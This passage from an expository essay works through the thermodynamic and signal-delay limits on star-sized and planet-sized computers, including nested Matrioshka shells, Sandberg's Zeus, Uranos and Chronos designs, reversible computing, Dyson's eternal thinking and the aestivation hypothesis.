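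The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the two shells together can erase exactly as many bits per second as the outer shell could alone. For example, a shell at 1,000 kelvin, well inside the orbit of Mercury, could erase 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second. A second shell at the Earth's distance could then erase 8.2 × 10⁴⁶. Their total is 1.3 × 10⁴⁷, the same as for a single shell at the Earth's distance. This holds for any number of shells. Building the inner ones takes material and maintenance, so Wright concluded that "Matrioshka brains are not computationally ideal."

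Nesting shells reduces the total computation when the engines are realistic. An engine reaches the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T/Tₛ, only if it runs infinitely slowly. A common model of an engine running at maximum power uses 1 − √(T/Tₛ) instead. Under that model, the single shell at the Earth's distance erases 1.0 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, and adding the 1,000-kelvin shell inside it cuts the total by 18 percent, to 8.2 × 10⁴⁶. The total falls because the energy passes through two imperfect engines, and each adds entropy that could have come from computing.

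This undermines Bradbury's reason for nesting. He thought a single layer would use only 30 percent of a star's power, but an ideal shell at the Earth's distance can turn 93 percent of it into useful work, and the full-power engine in the model converts 74 percent. Thirty percent is about right for a good solar cell. Bradbury did not show how he got from there to 80 or 90 percent. He may have assumed that each layer takes 30 percent of the energy that reaches it and passes on the rest, so that five layers would use 83 percent and six would use 88 percent. But all the energy a layer uses turns into heat and reaches the next layer.

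The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a similar doubt at the time. He told Bradbury that the design was thermodynamically inefficient because each part would pollute the others with waste heat, and he saw no reason to collect energy, compute and erase bits all in the same place. Bradbury replied that his layers radiated only outward, so the heat was never pollution. In practice, the warm inner face of a panel also radiates heat back towards the star. Wright avoided this problem by assuming optical circulators, devices that stop returning light from retracing its path by sending it out through a different opening. Circulators exist, but not in anything like the numbers needed to line a shell around a star. Dai was right to be suspicious, because even with perfect circulators the inner shells add nothing to the number of bits erased.

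The calculation leaves out some merits of Bradbury's design. It counts the total number of erasures but ignores signal delays, which would be shorter within a small inner shell because its parts would be much closer together. It also ignores the supply of different elements, which was half of Bradbury's argument. An ideal inner shell would not reduce the total number of erasures, so the only drawback to adding one for these reasons would be having to build and run it.

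### When nesting does help

Nested shells are useful for tasks whose output depends on the energy used rather than the number of bits erased. A water pump in a space habitat needs the same energy to lift a litre whether its surroundings are warm or cold. The habitat then radiates that energy away as heat, which an engine further out can use again.

Wright worked through an example with five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, around a star at 6,000 kelvin. Each shell can extract between 67 and 83 percent of the star's output as useful work. The total is about 3.6 times the star's output because the sum counts the same energy each time a shell uses it. The outermost shell still radiates exactly what the star supplies, so no energy is created. An infinite number of shells over the same range of temperatures would get 5.4 times the star's output, so five provide most of the benefit.

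The outer shells would be enormous. Garrett's *Slysh haloes* (2026) puts a complete 10-kelvin shell around the Sun at a radius of 1,554 au, about fifty times the distance to Neptune. Leaving out the two coldest shells reduces the total to 2.2 times the star's output, and the largest of the remaining three would fit between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. The shells' heat is also harder to use than sunlight. Jiang and Das point out that a shell below about 1,200 kelvin gives off mostly low-energy infrared light, which current devices convert poorly into electricity. They suggest focusing this light with mirrors to drive heat engines.

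Today's computers use millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit, according to Scharf and Witkowski, and most of it goes into charging and discharging circuits, which takes about the same energy at any temperature where the chip works. Wright accepts that a Matrioshka brain might make sense for computers like these. Nesting would therefore help a civilisation whose computers were as wasteful as ours, but not one whose computers were close to the Landauer limit. The extra shells would gain the wasteful civilisation a factor of two to four. Improving its chips could gain it a factor of a million and would not require dismantling planets.

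### How much more a bigger shell can do

If only the outermost shell matters, the obvious way to get more computing is to make that shell bigger and colder. The returns are poor. The rate of erasure rises roughly in proportion to 1/T, and the shell's temperature falls only as the square root of its radius, so the rate grows as √R. The area, and therefore the mass at a given thickness, grows as R². Putting these together,

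r ∝ M^(1/4).

Doubling the mass adds about 19 percent to the rate, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. Wright estimated that a layer one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun needs roughly the mass of the Earth. For comparison, he put the total area of solar panels orbiting the Earth at about 0.1 square kilometres, which could block less than a billionth of a billionth of the Sun's light.

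A builder with only a little material should put it as close to the star as possible. A panel there receives so much more light that it can waste a larger share and still do more work. For one small panel doing energy-based work, the best distance is only about 1.6 times the star's radius, where almost any hardware would melt, so in practice the melting point sets the minimum distance. As the builder adds panels, they start to block each other's light, and it becomes worth moving them outward. If the panels follow random orbits, the best radius for computing is about 70 percent of the radius of a solid shell with the same area. The panels would then have about twice the area of the sphere they occupied, but because they overlap, around 13 percent of the starlight would still escape. Wright therefore expects real Dyson spheres to be fairly hot, compact and leaky.

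A group that included Wright repeated this preference after a workshop on star-powered and black-hole-powered minds at MIT in June 2025. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also reported a serious difficulty with any swarm. According to the astronomer Brian Lacki, an unsteered swarm can become unstable within a few orbits, or a few years at the Earth's distance, as debris from each collision causes more collisions. Small panels could steer by tilting against the pressure of sunlight, so this need not rule out a swarm. But the steering would have to keep working for as long as the computer did, and a Matrioshka brain would need it in every layer.

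In August 2026, Garrett gave the most direct reply to Wright's case for hot, compact swarms. He accepts the formulas but doubts that mass is the resource a civilisation would run short of. A compact swarm gets the most computing out of each kilogram, while a large, cold one gets the most out of each joule, and a very old civilisation might care more about energy. He suggests using film that weighs 5 grams per square metre, similar to the material of today's solar sails. At 12 kelvin, a swarm made of 8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of this film, or 0.4 of Jupiter's mass, could use the Sun's entire output.

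By Wright's formula, Garrett's cold swarm would erase about 35 times as many bits a second as the shell at the Earth's distance. If made of the same film, the shell would need only 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than twice the mass of the largest asteroid, Ceres. The cold swarm therefore uses more than 500,000 times as much film for 35 times the computing. Garrett is more persuasive about partial swarms, since capturing a ten-thousandth of the Sun's light at 12 kelvin would take only slightly more material than the present Kuiper belt contains. He concedes that nobody can know in advance which shortage would matter to a real civilisation. His proposal does not strengthen the case for nesting, because each panel collects its own starlight.

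These sums also make Bradbury's mass budget look loose. His 10²⁶ kilograms would cover a sphere at the Earth's distance with about 360 kilograms per square metre. Jiang and Das assume 10²¹ kilograms for a Matrioshka brain, 100,000 times less, which would leave less than 4 grams per square metre for the collectors, computers, storage and radiators combined. The heat limit depends on a shell's temperature, so it is the same for both masses and doesn't show whether 4 grams of any material per square metre could do the computing.

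### How many brains

One of two simple ways to express the Sun's power as a number of human brains is to divide it by the 20 watts a brain uses. This gives 2 × 10²⁵ brains, as before, for a computer that is only as efficient as a brain.

The other calculation starts from the Landauer limit. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a mid-range estimate, and each operation erases one bit. A shell that erases 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second could then run about 10³² brains. Both calculations use the same Sun and the same brain, but the second gives an answer about seven million times as large because it assumes that engineers will build computers that much more efficient than brain tissue.

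The assumption of one erasure per operation is also doubtful. Scharf and Witkowski's figure of about 1,000 bit operations for one calculation with decimal numbers would reduce the total to 10²⁹ brains. Estimates of the brain's computation vary even more. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's maximum at 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and counts 128 bits for each. With those figures, a star could run about 2 × 10²⁶ brains at the Landauer limit, only eight times the number found by dividing the star's power by 20 watts.

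| Efficiency of the computer | What a brain needs | Brains the Sun could run |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a brain | 20 watts | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Landauer limit | 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1 erasure each | 10³² |
| Landauer limit | 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 erasures each | 10²⁹ |
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 128 erasures each | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| A million times worse than the Landauer limit | 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 erasures each | 10²³ |

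The 2025 estimate implies that the brain's computing is already close to the Landauer limit. It attributes about 3 of the brain's 15 to 20 watts to computing and communication, which is only 1.26 times the limit for the estimated number of erasures. This is hard to believe. Even in protein building, a fairly efficient process, a cell uses about 25 times the theoretical minimum energy to add one building block, according to figures cited by Scharf and Witkowski. A single nerve impulse moves enormous numbers of charged atoms across a cell membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back. It would be remarkable if a whole brain made of such cells came much closer to the limit than protein building does.

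The computers in the last row of the table are closest to current technology and are a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. A shell of them around the Sun could run about 10²³ brains, if someone had a program that worked like a brain. The same sunlight could power nearly 200 times as many living brains.

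## Compact designs and the outer limits of physics

A shell around a star has an enormous surface from which to shed heat, and a solid ball has far less. Doubling a ball's width gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a larger ball-shaped computer must either run hotter or produce less heat in each cubic metre. Sandberg worked out the consequences in a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* For a ball that cools only by radiating from its surface, the largest possible radius is

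R = 3σT⁴ / P,

where T is the highest temperature it can stand, P is the heat it produces in watts per cubic metre, and σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the power it radiates. At 3,600 kelvin, where ordinary materials melt, a solid mass of processors producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. If it produced as little heat as brain tissue, the radius could be two kilometres. A ball the size of the Earth would have to average less than 5 watts per cubic metre, about 300 times less than a resting human body.

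Coolant pipes and external radiators raise these limits, but the pipes fill more and more of the ball as it grows. Sandberg concluded that a planet-sized computer would have to be mostly storage unless it could compute while producing almost no heat.

### Zeus, a cold planet of diamond

Zeus, one of three giant computers that Sandberg sketched in his 1999 study, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and a mass of about 10²⁵ kilograms, 1.8 times the Earth's. This "Jupiter brain" is about an eighth as wide as Jupiter. It could not be much bigger, because a solid diamond ball's weight would crush its chemical bonds at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. A looser structure could be larger, since halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass.

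Wiring takes up most of Zeus's volume. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across and form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, like the cortex of a brain. Each node has 100 links to others. Only one link in a hundred is long, but the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Fusion reactors outside a radiation shield supply the power.

Sandberg keeps Zeus at 4 kelvin, barely warmer than space. At that temperature its whole surface radiates only 10¹⁰ watts, about as much as ten very large data centres use, which is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. He credits it with up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but his own dimensions do not support that number. A layer of the thickness he gives has room for 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, not the 5 × 10³⁷ he printed. With one operation per node every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), the total is 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The same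 check lowers the memory from 10⁴⁷ bits to about 10⁴⁶. Sandberg thought each node might contain many processors, which would raise the speed again.

Even at the lower speed, Zeus would perform about 200 million operations for every bit it can erase. Using the printed figure, the ratio is 4 × 10¹⁶. A computer that erased one bit per operation could therefore use only a tiny fraction of this hardware's capacity. If Zeus were only as efficient as a brain, 10¹⁰ watts would run 500 million brains, far fewer than there are people.

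A warmer Zeus could erase bits much faster, because the erasure rate of a radiating ball rises as the cube of its temperature. At 300 kelvin it could erase about 1.6 × 10³⁸ bits a second, but it would need nearly three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sandberg chose the cold version because heat causes errors, and he was relying on a way of computing that rarely erases bits.

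### How to compute without erasing

An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has destroyed information and must release heat. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd describes a gate that avoids this, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Passing all three bits through the gate again restores their original values. Engineers can build any computation out of such gates.

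A long calculation done this way leaves a trail of intermediate results, and erasing them would generate heat again. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the program, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value. The calculation takes about twice as long and needs more memory, but only the input and the answer remain. In an ideal machine, the energy for each step comes from a battery and returns to it afterwards.

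*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) explains that running a real reversible computer at any finite speed loses energy as heat, much as friction does. The heat released by each operation is proportional to the speed. At half speed, each operation releases half as much heat, and the machine's power falls to a quarter because it also does half as many operations per second. Sandberg's blog post applies this to a ball of reversible processors with a radius of 470 metres. Running the processors at 3 percent of full speed cuts their heat output a thousandfold, so the ball can be a thousand times wider. It then does about 30 million times as much computing in total, but needs a billion times as much material.

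Correcting errors also takes energy, because it turns several possible wrong states into a single right one, which is a form of erasure. The chance that heat knocks a stored bit out of place is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier holding it. A barrier about as strong as a chemical bond (10⁻¹⁹ joules) is 24 times kT at room temperature, which gives odds of about one in 30 billion on each jolt. At 4 kelvin it is 1,800 times kT, and such errors practically never happen. A high barrier takes no extra energy to maintain. However, cosmic rays and faulty programs cause errors at any temperature, and a slower machine has more of them per operation. Bennett and colleagues point out that there is therefore a best speed, below which the extra energy lost to errors exceeds the energy saved by reducing friction.

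Contact with the outside world also produces heat. A reversible computer can undo a calculation because it still has all the inputs. It cannot undo a camera image, since the scene has changed. Each new observation takes up blank memory, and when the memory is full, the machine has to erase something, which releases heat. Sandberg notes that a planet-sized civilisation of software might ignore its surroundings. A machine like Zeus would be best suited to closed problems, such as pure mathematics or simulations, and least suited to watching the world and acting on it.

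Shared equally, Zeus's allowance gives each node only about 5,000 erasures per second, while the node performs a trillion operations in the same time. Signals between nodes draw on the same power. If the energy in every signal were lost, each link could carry only about 70 bits a second at 4 kelvin, so Zeus would have to recover nearly all of that energy. According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat, but Zeus needs reversible computing to work almost perfectly across a whole planet.

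In the exchange about waste heat, Wei Dai suggested to Bradbury that a single supercooled sphere should do the computing and send its unwanted bits elsewhere for erasure, either to the edge of the civilisation or to black holes. A black hole with the Sun's mass is less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, which makes it an excellent place to dump heat. Bradbury found the idea very interesting, but expected it to be much harder to carry out than to describe.

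### A swarm and a ball of quarks

Uranos, the second design, is a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It uses 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, everything in the solar system apart from the Sun, hydrogen and helium. Sandberg assumed it turns 30 percent of the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts into useful work, which is 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts. He printed 3 × 10²⁵, a quarter of that, so his erasure rate should rise to 3.2 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second. The corrected rate is about a quarter of the ideal limit Wright's formula gives for a shell at the same distance.

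The number of nodes in Uranos needs correcting too. The material is enough for about 2 × 10³³ nodes, which at Zeus's speed would perform 2 × 10⁴⁵ operations a second instead of the printed 10⁵¹. Unless each node contained many processors, Uranos could then erase 16 bits for every operation and would not need reversible computing. It has 17 times the mass of Zeus but can erase about 10¹⁴ times as many bits, because its surface is enormous and it runs on sunlight. Sandberg suggested combining the two designs, with cold spheres like Zeus storing information outside a swarm that processes it.

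He also looked for the shell size that would erase the most bits, and found a radius of 6.8 × 10¹⁴ metres, about 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, at a temperature of 6 kelvin. His formula gives 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ erasures a second for this shell, but the paper reports 1.2 × 10⁵⁰. He rejected the design as impractical because of the material it would need and the signal delays.

Chronos, the third design, begins with the collapse of a star cluster. Half of the cluster's 10³⁶ kilograms ends up in a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres. Quark matter is a hypothetical substance made from the particles inside protons and neutrons. Sandberg assumed that a few quarks could hold one bit and change state as fast as nuclear reactions do, in about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, which gives 10⁸⁵ operations a second. The ball would have a temperature of a billion kelvin and radiate as much power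 as a quasar. A billion one-kilogram black holes would supply the energy, and each would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds unless something kept feeding it.

Chronos cannot work as described, because that much mass becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, slightly more than the Sun's. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to hold the ball up, but by the formula he gives for spinning bodies, material circling 100 kilometres from the centre at almost the speed of light would still have thousands of times too little spin. He also mentions an alternative, a group of much smaller balls orbiting one another, which would avoid the collapse. It would still depend on quark matter being able to hold stable patterns, and he admits that quark matter might be uniform throughout.

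| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km radius | Swarm at 1 au | Ball of quark matter, 100 km radius |
| Mass (kg) | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| Temperature (kelvin) | 4 | 395 | 10⁹ |
| Memory (bits) | about 10⁴⁶ | about 10⁵¹ | 5 × 10⁶¹ |
| Operations per second | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁸⁵ |
| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 3.2 × 10⁴⁶ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
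| Main limits | Heat, carbon supply, strength of diamond | Supply of matter, the Sun's output | Collapses into a black hole |

The figures for Zeus and Uranos include the corrections above, and those for Chronos are Sandberg's own.

### The most that a kilogram could do

Some limits apply to every computer, whatever its builders make it from. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits speed. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). A computer has to make such a change for each operation, so it can perform at most

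2E / πħ operations per second.

Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, one joule of energy allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up, so the theorem does not determine how much heat the computer gives off. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the maximum total speed, since each one then runs more slowly.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold no more than

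2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. In terms of mass, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram multiplied by each metre of radius. The bound is extremely generous. As Sandberg calculated, it would let a single hydrogen atom hold about four million bits, and nobody has any idea how to write them there.

Lloyd applied these limits to one kilogram of matter in one litre. By E = mc², the kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is more than 200,000 times the corrected figure for Uranos, which uses most of the solid material of a solar system. To estimate its memory, Lloyd counted the possible states of radiation with that much energy in a litre and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's formula allows.

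The result is a bound rather than a design, because it treats all the energy in the kilogram's mass as available for computing. A builder would have to turn the matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and then control it precisely enough to compute with it. The computer could radiate errors away from its surface at no more than about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second, so at most one operation in ten billion could go wrong. Even at that error rate, the kilogram would have to take in and give out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and would replace all its energy in less than a nanosecond.

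Lloyd's estimate for matter that stays solid is much lower. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Erasing a bit with each operation at room temperature would take more than 150 times the power that the Earth receives from the Sun. Reading out 10²³ bits through a connection that carries 10¹² bits a second would take about 3,000 years. In any machine that people might build, heat and wiring become serious obstacles long before quantum mechanics does.

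Landauer, who discovered that erasing information dissipates energy, distrusted simple formulas that derive a computer's speed from its energy. In a remark that Sandberg uses as an epigraph, he complained that anyone could write such a formula on a napkin, but "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Lloyd's version rests on a theorem, so we can safely use it to reject a claim that a one-kilogram computer will perform 10⁶⁰ operations a second. However, the theorem is only an upper limit and gives no reason to expect that such a computer will reach 10⁴⁰.

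### Thinking forever

A computer with a limited supply of energy can also do more by taking longer. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether living things could have an unlimited number of thoughts on a limited amount of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so it could move into whatever form suited a cold universe. He also assumed that if a creature and its surroundings were at half the absolute temperature, it would live the same life at half the speed. Each thought would use half as much energy, and thoughts would come half as often, so the creature would need a quarter of the power.

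Cooling alone does not achieve this. At very low temperatures, the heat a body can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, which is faster than the square law for the heat it produces. Below a certain point it could no longer keep cool. Dyson's solution was hibernation, with a society thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiators caught up. In his example, the temperature T and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe:

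- The rate of thinking is proportional to the waking fraction times T, or t^(−3/4). Added up over time, the number of thoughts grows as t^(1/4), without limit.
- The power used is proportional to the waking fraction times T², or t^(−9/8). Added up over all future time, the energy is finite.

The total number of thoughts doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times as old. Dyson found that about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours, would sustain a society as complex as present-day humanity forever.

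Dyson saw that an immortal society would run out of memory, since a fixed number of atoms can store only a fixed number of digital bits. He suggested storing information in continuously varying quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which a society could measure more finely as the universe expanded. Sandberg objected that Bekenstein's limit still applies to any society that stays within a fixed region, so such a society would eventually have to start repeating itself.

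Frank Tipler's Omega Point requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Dyson had calculated that life in such a universe would need infinite energy to have a finite number of thoughts, because its surroundings would keep getting hotter. Tipler proposed drawing energy from the collapse itself, which could be faster in some directions than in others. If t is the time left before the end, the available energy grows as 1/t while the temperature grows only as t^(−1/3). The amount of computing then grows as t^(−2/3), which has no limit as t approaches zero. Life could therefore have an infinite number of thoughts in a finite time, if it could steer the collapse of the entire universe and unknown physics did not interrupt the last moments.

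In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, there will be no collapse and no Omega Point. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's scheme fails as well. If the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, every observer has a horizon beyond which they can never reach, so the energy available to them is finite. The horizon also produces a faint radiation with a fixed temperature, and nothing can get colder than that without refrigeration. Each thought therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

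Krauss and Starkman thought the scheme would fail even without cosmic acceleration. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and any clock made from a finite number of parts will eventually break while everyone is asleep. Reversible computing does not help for long, because a finite machine has a finite number of states and must sooner or later erase something or repeat the same thoughts.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that analogue computers could save the core of his argument, but he accepted that his original scheme fails if the acceleration continues. Whether it does depends on the unexplained "dark energy" that drives it. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) reviews the competing models and finds that life could not continue forever in most of them. The deadline is not pressing, since Krauss and Starkman's estimates of how long a civilisation's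 energy could last start at about 10⁵⁰ years. The deadline limits how many thoughts a mind could ever have, but not how good each one could be.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used the cooling of the universe to explain why we see no aliens. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and in about 1.4 trillion years space will reach its minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore gather its resources and shut down until the universe had cooled. Sandberg and his colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season.

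The proposal requires civilisations that arose long before ours, spread widely and can defend their territory. They must also be united enough that no faction starts using resources early, and their guards and stores must be almost invisible.

The paper's own calculations greatly reduce the reward. A working computer warms itself, and near the minimum temperature it would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider a different version more realistic, in which a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin on 10¹⁰ watts, the same power as Zeus. Each joule then allows about 300 million times as much computation as at today's 2.7 kelvin, a large gain but far below 10³⁰. Stars would also keep burning during the wait. They treat this as a minor loss because a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass.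 That is reasonable only for a civilisation that can turn any kind of matter completely into energy, since one that relied on nuclear fusion would be losing its fuel.

Bennett and colleagues found a more basic mistake. Erasing a bit uses up negentropy rather than energy as such. Negentropy is their term for the difference between how disordered something is and how disordered it could become. One bit of it erases one bit of memory at any temperature. The energy required depends on the temperature of space only if the computer dumps its disorder into space, and it has other places to put it.

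Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the heat flowing between them can power a machine that clears a computer's memory and moves its disorder into the cold rock, until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the rocks were initially, not on the temperature of space. The present universe is full of matter out of equilibrium, so a civilisation with good enough technology can start computing now without losing anything later.

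Bennett and colleagues agree that a civilisation would benefit from waiting once it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every difference of this kind. Until then, it could even seal some of today's background radiation in a large box and use that later as its warm or cold rock. They warn that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe. If they are right, though, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible has an extra reason, because space is cooling, to gather matter as early as it can, including matter that is now useless.

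## Signal delay and whether a giant system could be one mind

A civilisation that gathers more matter can do more computing, but the matter also takes up more space, and no signal can cross that space faster than light. In a computer as wide as the galaxy, a signal would take 100,000 years to travel from one side to the other. Whether such a computer could be a single mind depends partly on how much computing its parts do in the time it takes a signal to pass between them.

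### The delay ratio

Sandberg expressed this as one number, the delay ratio S. It is the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time of one processing step:

S = length / (signal speed × step time).

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per step, so S is very roughly 1. Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes slower neurons and a range of delays, and gives values from 0.1 to 10. For a chip with a step of one nanosecond, S is about 0.3. Brains and chips spend little time waiting for signals from their own parts, but giant machines would spend much more.

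| System | Signal delay | One step | S | Same wait at a neuron's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1 | 0.001 seconds |
| Zeus | 0.04 seconds | 10⁻¹² seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 15 months |
| Uranos | 11 minutes | 10⁻¹² seconds | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 21,000 years |
| Chronos | 0.0003 seconds | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds | about 10²⁰ | 3 billion years |
| A galaxy | 100,000 years | 10⁻¹² seconds | 3 × 10²⁴ | 100 trillion years |

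The last column shows how long the wait would feel if each step felt as long as a neuron's. Chronos, the ball of quark matter, is much smaller than Zeus but has a far higher ratio because its parts would work much faster.

The ratio S would fall if the parts ran more slowly. It would return to 1 if Zeus took 25 steps a second, Uranos took one every 11 minutes, and a galaxy-sized system took one every 100,000 years.

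A signal takes 200,000 years to cross the galaxy and return, so there has been time for about 69,000 exchanges between the two sides in the universe's 13.8 billion years. If an exchange between distant parts of a human brain takes a tenth of a second, that many exchanges would fill less than two hours of human thought. The roughly 100 trillion years before the last stars burn out would allow 500 million exchanges, equivalent to about 19 months of thought.

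These figures measure only how often the two sides could respond to each other. Each side could do an enormous amount of thinking between messages if it had millions of star-sized computers and 100,000 years to prepare a reply. But such an exchange seems more like a correspondence between two civilisations than a single mind's train of thought.

### Why wiring crowds out processors

The connections between the parts of a mind also take up space in a solid machine. In Zeus, the long links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, although each node has only one. An average long link is 12,000 kilometres long, and Sandberg gave it a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, like a fibre a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. Its volume is therefore 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres. Each link joins two nodes, so each node's share is half of that, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres. The node itself takes up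 only 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres.

Zeus already saves fibre by being a "small-world" network, in which most links go to neighbours and a few long ones let a message reach any node in a few hops. If every node were linked directly to every other node, Zeus would need about 10⁵⁷ links, and the fibre would fill a cube more than five light-years wide.

Making the ball bigger also lengthens the long links. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume, but each node needs twice as much fibre, so there is room for only four times as many nodes. By Sandberg's formula, the layer of nodes at the surface would get no thicker as the ball grew. Sandberg also assumes fibres narrower than a wavelength of visible light, so real ones would probably need more room.

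A swarm such as Uranos avoids most of this problem by sending light beams through empty space, where they can cross without disrupting each other, but its delays are much longer.

### Small and fast or large and slow

Some critics conclude that Jupiter brains are pointless because a small machine would think faster. Sandberg's figures support their argument well. A human mind takes about a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole. A software mind running at the same speed could therefore spread over about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth, before signal delay slowed it down. If it ran a million times faster, the limit would be 30 metres. Someone who wanted the fastest possible thinker would make it the size of a building and use any spare material to build more.

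The critics are right about problems that need one long, fast train of thought, but their argument is weaker for problems that divide into separate pieces or need a vast memory. Bradbury accepted that a growing Matrioshka brain would bring diminishing returns, because the densest processors need large radiators, which force the processors apart and lengthen the delays. But he thought the best design depended on the problem, and he distinguished the speed a mind needs to survive in its environment from the speed it needs among its peers. A mind on its own could be slow because the universe changes slowly, but a mind with faster rivals might not survive long enough to finish its thought.

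Sandberg responds to the problem of delay by pointing out that human brains have it too. Fast, specialised systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. He cites experiments suggesting that actions can begin several hundred milliseconds before a person is aware of them, even though the conscious mind feels unified and believes it started them. A larger mind could have more layers. If the lowest layer consisted of Zeus's nodes, 0.3 millimetres wide, and each layer was ten times wider and ten times slower than the one below, a single system about eleven layers up would span the planet and take roughly 25 steps a second. Sandberg suggests that a civilisation organised this way could find the outside world moving at a convenient speed while its individual members found it frozen.

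Layering works in the brain partly because the lower layers are simple. The systems that keep a person upright don't pursue projects of their own. In Zeus, every node would complete 40 billion steps while a message crossed the planet, and a cluster of nodes might be cleverer than a human being. At a neuron's pace, that many steps would take 15 months, so a cluster would have plenty of time to start projects without the top layer's knowledge. Layers can keep a giant mind unified only if the clever parts lower down continue to cooperate.

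A third view is that anything much larger than a planet would be a society rather than a single self. The 30,000-kilometre limit is the best argument for this view, but it applies only to a mind that has to keep up with humans, and nothing in physics prevents a slower self. In Uranos, a signal's round trip takes 22 minutes, so the back-and-forth signalling that a human brain does in one second would take nearly four hours. A planet-sized system would not necessarily be a single self either. When a blog reader asked Sandberg what a Jupiter brain was, he said it might be one gigantic intellect or "a society of minds living in virtual realities."

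### Split brains and nations

The disagreement is partly about whether "one mind" means a single stream of consciousness or a single agent whose parts all work towards the same goals. Real systems provide some evidence about both kinds of unity.

The corpus callosum is a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the human brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In the classic experiments on these patients, a word shown on the patient's left reaches only the right half of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, so the patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand picks out the object the word named. In ordinary life such patients mostly behave like one person. Philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about whether they have one consciousness or two.

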